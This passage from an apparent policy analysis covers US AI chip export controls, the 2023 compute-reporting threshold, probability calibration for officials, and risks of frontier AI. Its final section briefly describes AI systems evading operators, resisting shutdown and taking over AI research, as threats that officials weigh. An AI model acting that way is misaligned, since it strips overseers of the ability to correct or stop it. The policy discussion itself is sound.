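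By then some of CSET's people had moved to the White House. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records, obtained under freedom of information law, showing that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cyber security, to help develop AI policy. Buchanan came on an IPA assignment, a temporary federal post for someone from a university or non-profit.

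The documents establish who hired Buchanan and for what. The Examiner's account of Buchanan's part in the chip controls relied on the news site Semafor, which called Buchanan "one of the key architects". In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled arriving in 2021 with hypotheses that seemed sound but that nobody could yet prove, particularly that AI would matter to national security and that its progress would depend on computing power. ChinaTalk credits a small White House team with acting on export controls before most people saw the point of them. Buchanan presumably already knew CSET's research, so nobody at the centre would have needed to lobby for it.

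Matheny's part in the final rule is less certain. According to OECD's *Jason Matheny*, he had left to run RAND by July 2022. That was three months before the controls came out, so he could have shaped the early work but not approved the final text. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had far more authority than either of them, and Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Sullivan an architect of the controls too. The basic idea was not new, since the first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Officials already knew that chips gave them leverage over China, though CSET's studies may have helped them see where the leverage was greatest.

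The decision started to become public in September 2022. According to the timeline in Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, Reuters reported on the 11th that the Commerce Department intended to restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to China. On the 16th, Sullivan gave a speech that *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats as a break with the past. Sullivan said that the government had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. It would now seek "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

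On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rules. They aimed to restrict China's ability to buy certain high-end chips with possible military uses, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase* explains that the bureau used an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force and take public comments afterwards. The rules also barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting certain chip work in China, and companies had to suspend some activities there immediately unless they could get an exemption.

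Sullivan and outside analysts described different aims for the export controls, and each aim needs its own test. Sullivan said that export controls could hurt adversaries and even "degrade their battlefield capabilities", according to Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. CSIS described the 2022 controls as a way to weaken China's AI capabilities over time, with less concern for its immediate progress. The controls could slow China's AI industry with little effect on its army if the army got first pick of scarce chips.

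Companies adapted quickly. Nvidia offered Chinese customers slower versions of its controlled chips, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover them. CSIS describes a longer series of moves and counter-moves between the United States and China, and gaps in enforcement.

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued a separate "diffusion" rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The 2022 controls on China stayed in force, with amendments, and in 2026 Nvidia still needed a licence to sell the H200 there. People easily confuse the two. The Washington Examiner, for example, followed its account of Buchanan's work on chip sales to China by saying that Trump's administration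 had ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, which is true only of the diffusion rule.

The Commerce Department did become more willing to grant those licences, and in 2026 it approved about a quarter of the millions of chips that companies had asked to send. The applications are useful but limited evidence on the effect of the controls. Companies still wanted to ship millions of American chips to China four years after the controls began, so Chinese manufacturers had evidently not replaced Nvidia for every buyer. CSET's finding about dependence therefore still seemed at least partly right.

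It is harder to tell whether the controls slowed China's army or its AI laboratories, because nobody knows what they would have built with free access to American chips. Licence data also leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rented abroad. The controls may even have helped Chinese chip makers by keeping their strongest competitor out of part of the Chinese market.

According to ChinaTalk's summary, Buchanan's view in late 2025 was that a lead in computing power gives the United States time but does not make it safe. He thought the lead would disappear without more energy, better enforcement and wider use of AI inside government. A critic could reply that this makes the policy hard to fault, since its designers can always blame a disappointing result on how later officials used the time.

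### Reporting the largest training runs

Export controls gave the government some control over where chips went abroad, but little information about how American companies used them at home. In March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny suggested to a Senate committee that officials consider tracking where AI computing hardware goes and what people use it for. This was one of eight proposals, and Matheny gave no numbers.

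Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government, and gave clusters of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips as an example. Developers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to protect it from theft and submit it to an independent assessment, and might have to hold it back until they had fixed any serious problem. The other two witnesses, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET, also came from research organisations (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023).

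President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, six weeks after the hearing. It set out eight principles and priorities for AI and placed duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition reproduced in CNAS (2023) covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Developers can't be sure before training whether a model will meet this definition, so the order set an interim test based on computing. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security around the model and the results of safety tests.

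Accounts of RAND's part in the order differ. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited several of them in a hostile letter to Matheny that also accused RAND of close ties to AI companies and their donors. According to the letter, Politico had reported that a senior RAND scientist and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order.

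All of this could be true. A long draft is still an initial recommendation if White House lawyers later rewrite it, and Matheny's staff could have helped without his involvement. Only the drafts would show how much of the original text remained in the final version.

Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals, but the public texts do not match that closely. Alstott wanted an independent assessment that could delay a release, whereas the order required developers to report their test results. The order also required reporting of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each, or ten times the size in Alstott's example. Both texts do use the figure of 10^26 and address screening orders for synthetic DNA. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the White House took its ideas from the testimony. The White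 House was probably well into drafting the order by mid-September, and if RAND was already helping, Alstott may have recommended to senators what the order was going to contain anyway.

### The threshold and the order's short life

An operation here is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose an AI chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run gets 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The cost of reaching the threshold then follows in three steps:

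> 10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
>
> 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
>
> 69 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $140 million

A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about 290 days, and one of 100,000 about 29 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total leaves out staff, data and failed attempts. At 30% utilization instead of 40%, the same run would cost about $185 million.

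The threshold appealed to regulators. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins and would not spend $140 million on chips unintentionally. Officials don't have to predict what the model will be able to do, which even its developer may not know. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more computing than anyone had used for an AI system by then, so at first the duty would fall only on the next models from a few rich companies.

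But officials care about what a model can do, and the amount of computing is only a rough guide to that, one that gets rougher as algorithms improve. Alstott's own testimony listed more efficient algorithms among the exponentially growing causes of AI progress. If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. At the same chip prices, it would then cost about $17 million. Its developer would not have to report it, even though it could do everything the reported model could.

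Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. If $2 buys twice as many operations, a run at the threshold costs about $70 million, and more companies can afford one. After several years, officials could be receiving reports on models well behind the frontier while missing smaller, more capable ones. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

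The order required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date, which is a sensible remedy if officials know whether to raise or lower the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models, along with many harmless ones. To choose well, officials need test results that show what models of different sizes can do. The threshold can therefore help them decide whom to question, but it can't replace testing.

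Nobody had to make that revision, because the order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, in one of his first acts on returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). In April 2024, two RAND researchers had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Cruz's letter quoted the warning, though mainly to show that RAND wanted more regulation.

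In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* counted roughly two months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the government's attempt at a unified response. If the 2023 reporting requirement had still applied, and Mythos had crossed its threshold, Anthropic would have had to tell officials about the training. Officials might have used the time to prepare, but they might also have waited.

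Ruth Whittaker (2026) of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, thought executive orders were the wrong tool altogether. Whittaker complained that since 2023 the government had put in place and removed the guardrails for frontier models several times, "simply by the stroke of a pen".

### How the research got through, and what lasted

None of these decisions required a new law. The Air Force could change where its own bombers refuelled, the Commerce Department already controlled exports, and Biden relied on powers that Congress had granted long before. The researchers therefore had to convince only a fairly small number of people in the executive branch, and they had unusually good access to them. The Air Force requested and paid for RAND's bases study. CSET chose its own subject, and then some of its staff went to work in the White House. By 2023 Matheny and Alstott had moved from the White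 House to RAND and could advise their former colleagues. In none of the three cases does a published report alone seem to have persuaded officials.

Only people with permission to read the bases study could debate it, and much of the surviving account is RAND's own. With the AI measures, anyone can compare the testimony with the order or look up who hired whom. But politicians and reporters have been more interested in whether the advisers had improper motives than in whether the advice was right. After several years, there should be more public evidence on the second question.

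The decisions also fared differently after a change of president. Trump kept the 2022 chip controls but dropped the diffusion rule and the order on AI. Legal form does not explain the difference, because he could have withdrawn the chip controls about as easily as the other two. Limits on China had support in both parties, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on chip licences had shown. The reporting duty had no comparable Republican support, and by 2024 Cruz was calling it part of a plan to control speech. RAND's researchers were right that an act of Congress would have been harder to undo, but they would have needed Republican votes to get one.

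## Estimating uncertain outcomes and stating them to officials

The word "improbable" is of little use to an official who has to set a budget. RAND gives the example of US Army staff who thought a Japanese attack improbable in November 1941. An attack described that way might have a 2% chance or a 30% chance, and those would justify very different spending.

The word "fair" caused similar trouble in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Sixteen years later, General Gray, who had worked on the assessment, still regretted not having insisted on figures. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) quotes a history according to which Gray thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings of the whole project.

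By 2011 some officials used numbers to state probabilities. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama could see from the numbers how large the disagreement was, though they did not settle it.

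### Calibration and the Brier score

A single event can't show whether a probability was right, so bin Laden's presence in the compound doesn't make 60% a better estimate than 40%. A long record of estimates can show an adviser's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements they rate at 70% will be true.

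The Brier score summarizes a record of probability estimates in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says 75% scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the statement is true and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if it is false. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.335.

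Suppose an adviser gives many statements a 90% chance and only 57% of them are true. The expected scores for three possible answers are:

> Saying 90%: 0.57 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.90)² = 0.354
>
> Saying 57%: 0.57 × (1 − 0.57)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.57)² = 0.245
>
> Saying 50%: 0.57 × (1 − 0.50)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.50)² = 0.250

The adviser who says 90% scores worse than one who admits to knowing nothing. Nearly all of the 0.354 comes from the false statements, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

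The honest 57% is only slightly better than 50%, because calibration alone is of little use. An adviser also needs to tell likely statements from unlikely ones. A colleague might split the same statements into two equal halves and correctly give one half 90% and the other 24%. The average is still 57%, but the expected Brier score falls to about 0.136. An official would learn much more from this colleague, even though both advisers are perfectly calibrated.

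### How overconfident security officials are

The 90% and 57% in that example come from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the largest public study of how security officials judge uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2023 Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements. The officials were attending courses at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from organisations such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies.

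Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about present facts, so Friedman could score the answers at once. Some were forecasts, and the officials were even more overconfident about those.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. Members of the public in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better, since about 85% of the outcomes they rated at 95% happened. When Friedman's officials claimed certainty, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

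Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% would have done better by giving every statement a 50% chance. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were far too confident, and 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

The errors were also larger at the high end of the scale, where they reached 33 percentage points. At the low end, statements that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points. Friedman suspected that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. To test this, he wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers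 to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

This bias towards false positives matters for AI because officials often ask whether a model could do something dangerous. Friedman's example is the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium, but the tubes were actually for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends estimating the likelihood of the competing explanations together. If a new model's score on a weapons test jumps, an adviser might divide 100% probability among a real gain in ability, test questions that leaked into the training data, and a change in how the testers ran it.

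A little training helped. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The trained officials scored an average of 0.274 and the others 0.291, where lower is better, and 91% of the improvement came from being less certain. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The officials took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

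The study measures intuitions, because the officials answered quickly and alone, without the colleagues, sources and reviewers available for a staffed analysis. The percentages also depend on how hard the questions were, and the officials would probably have looked better on easier ones. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found instead that the analysts were not confident enough. Friedman responds that first impressions influence later analysis, and that senior officials often decide on intuition anyway, as the George W. Bush administration did when it assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

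Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. That seems sensible for an opinion offered in a meeting, but it would make good estimates worse if officials applied it to a team like the Canadian one. An official should ask how an adviser arrived at a 90% estimate, and how often their earlier 90% estimates were right, before discounting it.

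### Surveys, tournaments, trends and scenarios

An adviser on frontier AI rarely has such a record, particularly on the largest question, which is when AI will match people at most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) reviews the available forecasting methods. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked it and corrected errors, including invented citations.

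**Expert surveys** show what people in the field believe and how their beliefs change. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But for the full automation of labour, the median in the 2023 survey was 2116. The two questions differ a little, because employers might be slow to adopt a machine that can do a job, but 69 years is a very large gap. AI researchers know the technology but aren't necessarily good forecasters, and optimists may be more likely to enter the field. After three years of rapid progress, the 2023 answers are mainly useful as a baseline.

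**Forecasting tournaments and panels** collect estimates from people whose accuracy the organisers can score. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters there have a good record on short, well-defined questions, so they are worth consulting on whether a bill will pass by June, for example. Their AGI dates deserve less trust because nobody can score them yet. Metaculus also has to define AGI narrowly enough for someone to settle the question, which probably makes the date earlier. In one tournament, AI specialists and the best general forecasters still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.

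**Trend extrapolation** starts from measurements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. A task of 40 hours, a working week, is three doublings away from five hours:

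> At 7 months per doubling: 3 × 7 = 21 months, or September 2027
>
> At 4 months per doubling: 3 × 4 = 12 months, or December 2026

The four months are an assumption, meant to show how much depends on the pace. An adviser can compare each new test result with both dates to see which path the models are following. But an agent that fails half of its week-long tasks may be of little use to an employer and could still help an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trend in software tasks is also weak evidence about laboratory work, and no evidence of when the trend will break.

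Some forecasters instead extrapolate computing power to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough for a human-level system. The best-known model of this kind, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median date of around 2050. With newer data, similar models give about 2030. These models make every assumption visible, but their results depend heavily on guesses about how much computing the human brain does, which can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

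**Scenarios** describe one possible future in detail. *AI 2027*, a well-known example published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, traces how AI might take over AI research within a few years. Working through a scenario can help officials discover that no office has the authority to act, or that a plan needs two years when they might have six months. Officials should not read a scenario as a forecast. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Adding detail lowers that chance further, even though it makes the story more convincing. Kokotajlo's own estimate has since moved from about 2027 to about 2030.

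Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecast dates as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. They give the shift extra weight because several methods agree on it. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read one another's work and, as Sarma and colleagues warn, share social networks and incentives with AI companies. Company investment isn't independent evidence either, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions.

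Their main advice is to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This works well for cheap preparations that help in most futures, such as hiring people who can test models. It works less well when an official must choose between two precautions that would each use the same $60 million, because the official then needs at least a rough probability to judge whether a danger is likely enough to justify the cost.

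An adviser can often make more progress by asking a narrower question. The question "When will AGI arrive?" has no agreed meaning, so a computer scientist who answers 2030 may agree entirely with an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. The adviser could instead ask whether a model released before July 2027 will complete a particular hacking test without help. That question has a date and a clear answer, which may be all the department needs to know.

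### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems can now answer many such questions about as well as very good human forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bot team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer result was effectively a draw, because if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

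The choice of bot still matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Rankings can also mislead if they include entrants who skipped many questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on one of Anthropic's models came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

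Other contests have had similar results. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the leaderboard is public. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

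*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters it had tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price, so an official could have done as well by reading it. This seriously weakens claims about forecasting skill, but it matters less for an adviser, because no market sets a price on whether a department's software supplier will finish testing by June.

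Policy advice often needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious breach if a department replaces its encryption by 2027 and the chance if it waits until 2032. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told only that the probability is 20% can't tell whether any action would change it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard for anyone to score because the department will choose only one date, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other.

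For now, AI forecasts are probably most useful as a cheap second opinion. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, while an adviser can put fifty short questions to an AI system in an afternoon. If the AI system's estimate is 15% and the adviser's is 60%, one of the estimates is probably missing something, and the adviser should find out what before meeting with officials.

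### Words or numbers

American intelligence agencies have long preferred to express likelihood in words rather than numbers. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone the use of percentages. Mark Lowenthal warns in his widely used intelligence textbook that a number conveys "a degree of precision that does not exist", and a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Critics of numerical estimates fear that an official will mistake a hunch for a measurement and act on it too readily.

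Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 407 students at two American military colleges, mostly officers of about the rank of colonel. The students read about an invented decision, such as whether to send special forces to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance. All the students then rated their support for the mission, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

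Estimates given as numbers did not make participants more willing to act than estimates given in words. At the National War College, support was about the same with either. At Air University, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also made a group of more than 1,400 members of the public more cautious. The study can't show whether the numbers made people think harder about the risks or just made them uncomfortable. Caution also isn't always right, since a department that waits for better information about encryption leaves its files exposed in the meantime.

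In a second experiment, the National War College students and another group from the public judged 35 statements about world affairs, some using percentages and others using seven set phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". After the researchers put both kinds of answer on the same scale, the officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they chose extreme values more often. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference. Among officials with better than median scores, there was no significant difference between words and numbers.

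Expressing probabilities in words doesn't prevent overconfidence, though. In Friedman's 2025 study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Readers also misunderstand the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) that people understood probability terms better when researchers based the definitions on evidence of how people use them. People understood the terms less well with the official lists tested, including those of the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's list has 34 terms.

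Friedman helped produce much of this evidence and also argued for using numbers in his book *War and Chance* (2019). But the 2017 study is easier to trust because it reported a result that was awkward for his argument. The experiments suggest that the greater danger is in forming the estimate, when people are too quick to say 95%, and that officials handle a number fairly well once they have one.

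The objection about false precision is still partly valid for AI. An estimate of 30% may be based on hundreds of similar cases or on three people's guesses about something that has never happened, and the number alone doesn't show which. A vague word doesn't either, so the adviser has to give the basis for the estimate separately. The adviser also has to avoid figures like 27% when nobody could justify choosing them over 25%.

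### An estimate for the deputy secretary

The hypothetical encryption memo in an earlier section used the NSA's word "significant" and gave the deputy secretary no probability. If the deputy secretary asks for one, the adviser first needs a more specific question than "Is our encryption at risk?", with a date and a test that would let a stranger settle it later.

The adviser then asks six colleagues to write down their estimates before they discuss them, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's answer. Three estimate the chance that someone will publicly demonstrate an attack, and their median is 30%. The other three estimate the chance that nobody will, and their median is 80%. The medians add up to 110%, the same excess Friedman found, so the adviser scales the first down to 30 ÷ 110, or 27%, and rounds it to 25%. Six people are too few to prove anything statistically,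 but asking the question both ways is a quick check on whether the wording affects the answers.

The note that follows is as fictional as the department.

> INVENTED EXAMPLE
>
> **Question:** Before 1 January 2030, will anyone publicly show that they can read messages protected by an encryption method we use today?
>
> **Estimate:** Unlikely, about 25%. Our colleagues' estimates ranged from 10% to 50%.
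>
> **Main reasons:** Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too. But neither company sees an immediate threat, and it can take years to turn a mathematical weakness into a working attack. We have no record of similar cases to count, so this estimate is a judgement.
>
> **Strongest contrary view:** Our senior cryptographer says 50%, because AI models found these weaknesses, next year's models will be better, and past experience of how long attacks take may no longer apply.
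>
> **Early signs to watch:** The risk would look higher if a third group reported the same weakness, the companies named the algorithm, or the NSA brought forward its deadlines. If a third group succeeds before July, we would raise the estimate to at least 50%.

The number specifies what "unlikely" means, and the word helps readers who will remember the gist but forget the figure. The range shows how much informed colleagues disagree, but the truth may lie outside it, since six people who read the same news could all be wrong. Nakajima's experiment suggests that the reasons should include a sentence on method.

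The contrary view should be one that a competent person holds, stated in words that person would accept. Here it might change the decision, because at 25% the deputy secretary may be content to move the 40 most sensitive systems first, while at 50% the faster, more expensive option starts to look reasonable. Writing down the early signs in advance also lets the adviser raise the estimate in June without seeming to have changed sides.

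The weakest part of the note is its choice of question. A foreign intelligence service that could read the department's messages would keep quiet about it, so someone is more likely to have that ability by 2030 than to demonstrate it in public. The adviser chose to estimate the chance of a public demonstration because somebody can check that later. But the deputy secretary cares about whether anyone can read the messages, even in secret. The adviser should say so and give a separate, rougher estimate for that, perhaps 35%, even though nobody may ever be able to score it.

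## Weighing the benefits and dangers of frontier AI

Even if the deputy secretary knows that a harm has a 35% chance, they must still decide how much to give up to avoid it. For encryption the comparison is fairly simple, because the department can weigh its own money against the safety of its own files. Decisions about frontier AI itself are harder, because an official may have to weigh months of delay in useful products, a rival's military advantage, and a small chance of an irreversible disaster against one another.

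### RAND's five problems

It helps to start with a list of what could go wrong, so that nobody argues about one danger and forgets the rest. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee such a list, based on a paper written with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. They think AGI could cause five problems for national security:

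- A decisive new weapon could appear suddenly, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot hit back.
- National power could shift more slowly, as some armed forces learn to use AGI better than others.
- People without expertise could get step-by-step help with weapons of mass destruction or malware.
- An AI system could act on its own, in ways its makers did not intend, and resist attempts to turn it off.
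- The race to build AGI could destabilise relations between countries, because a government that feared losing might attack first.

Mitre suggested judging the Defense Department's next strategy against the five problems, and an adviser can do the same with smaller proposals. Suppose an official wants three months of tests before any company releases a frontier model. The tests might catch a model that would help an amateur make a pathogen, or one that evades its operators. But a three-month delay could also matter if a rival were close to a decisive weapon. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's argument, warns that reducing one of these risks could make another worse.

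How much the three-month delay matters depends on whether AGI suddenly produces a weapon or slowly shifts the balance of power. Mitre cites historical research suggesting that countries gain more from adopting a military technology well than from inventing it first. The delay would matter little if AGI follows that pattern, but it could matter a great deal if AGI produces a weapon that disarms an opponent in an afternoon.

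The list gives no probabilities. It also leaves out most of the benefits, such as medical research, which is understandable in testimony to an armed services committee. In a recorded version, Mitre did urge the government to experiment with military uses of AI and to plan for a loss of control or a Chinese lead.

### Keeping a lead over China

The case for putting the race with China first has four premises. AGI will determine much of a country's military and economic strength. The country that builds it first will gain an advantage that others can't easily overcome. China will keep building it whatever the United States does. And a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans and their allies than the risks of moving fast. Anyone who accepts all four will want American companies to build quickly, with few rules to slow them.

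Jake Sullivan's call in 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" was a moderate version of the argument for seeking a lead. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a congressional advisory commission on China went further and suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls the strongest version the "dominance doctrine", the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so this is an opponent's description.

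People who want the United States to lead in AI disagree about how to keep that lead. Some favour tight limits on chip exports. Others would let American companies sell chips to anyone and release models without compulsory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call this hands-off approach neither credible nor coherent as a security policy, since it would also arm America's rival.

The main objection to seeking a lead in AI is that a country gains little from winning if it can't control what it has built, and a race leaves less time to learn how. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could persuade officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

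An adviser can make that trade-off explicit without assigning an absolute value to either outcome. Suppose an all-out race would cut the chance that China takes the lead in AI by 20 percentage points, and an official thinks a Chinese lead is a fifth as bad as losing control of AI. The race is then worth running only if it adds less than 4 points (20 ÷ 5) to the chance of losing control. An official who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would accept up to 20 points. Two officials could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about racing, and another technical briefing would not resolve their disagreement.

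Supporters can reply that only a country with a lead can risk slowing down at the dangerous moment, which is close to Ben Buchanan's view that the chip controls gained time. This argument is good if the leader does slow down. But a government that always finds its lead too small never will, so supporters should say in advance what size of lead, or what test result, would be enough to justify slowing down.

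### Preventing a loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger put this danger first in the autumn of 2026. Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intend.

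Christiano's argument starts with the speed of AI progress. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Part of his evidence was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

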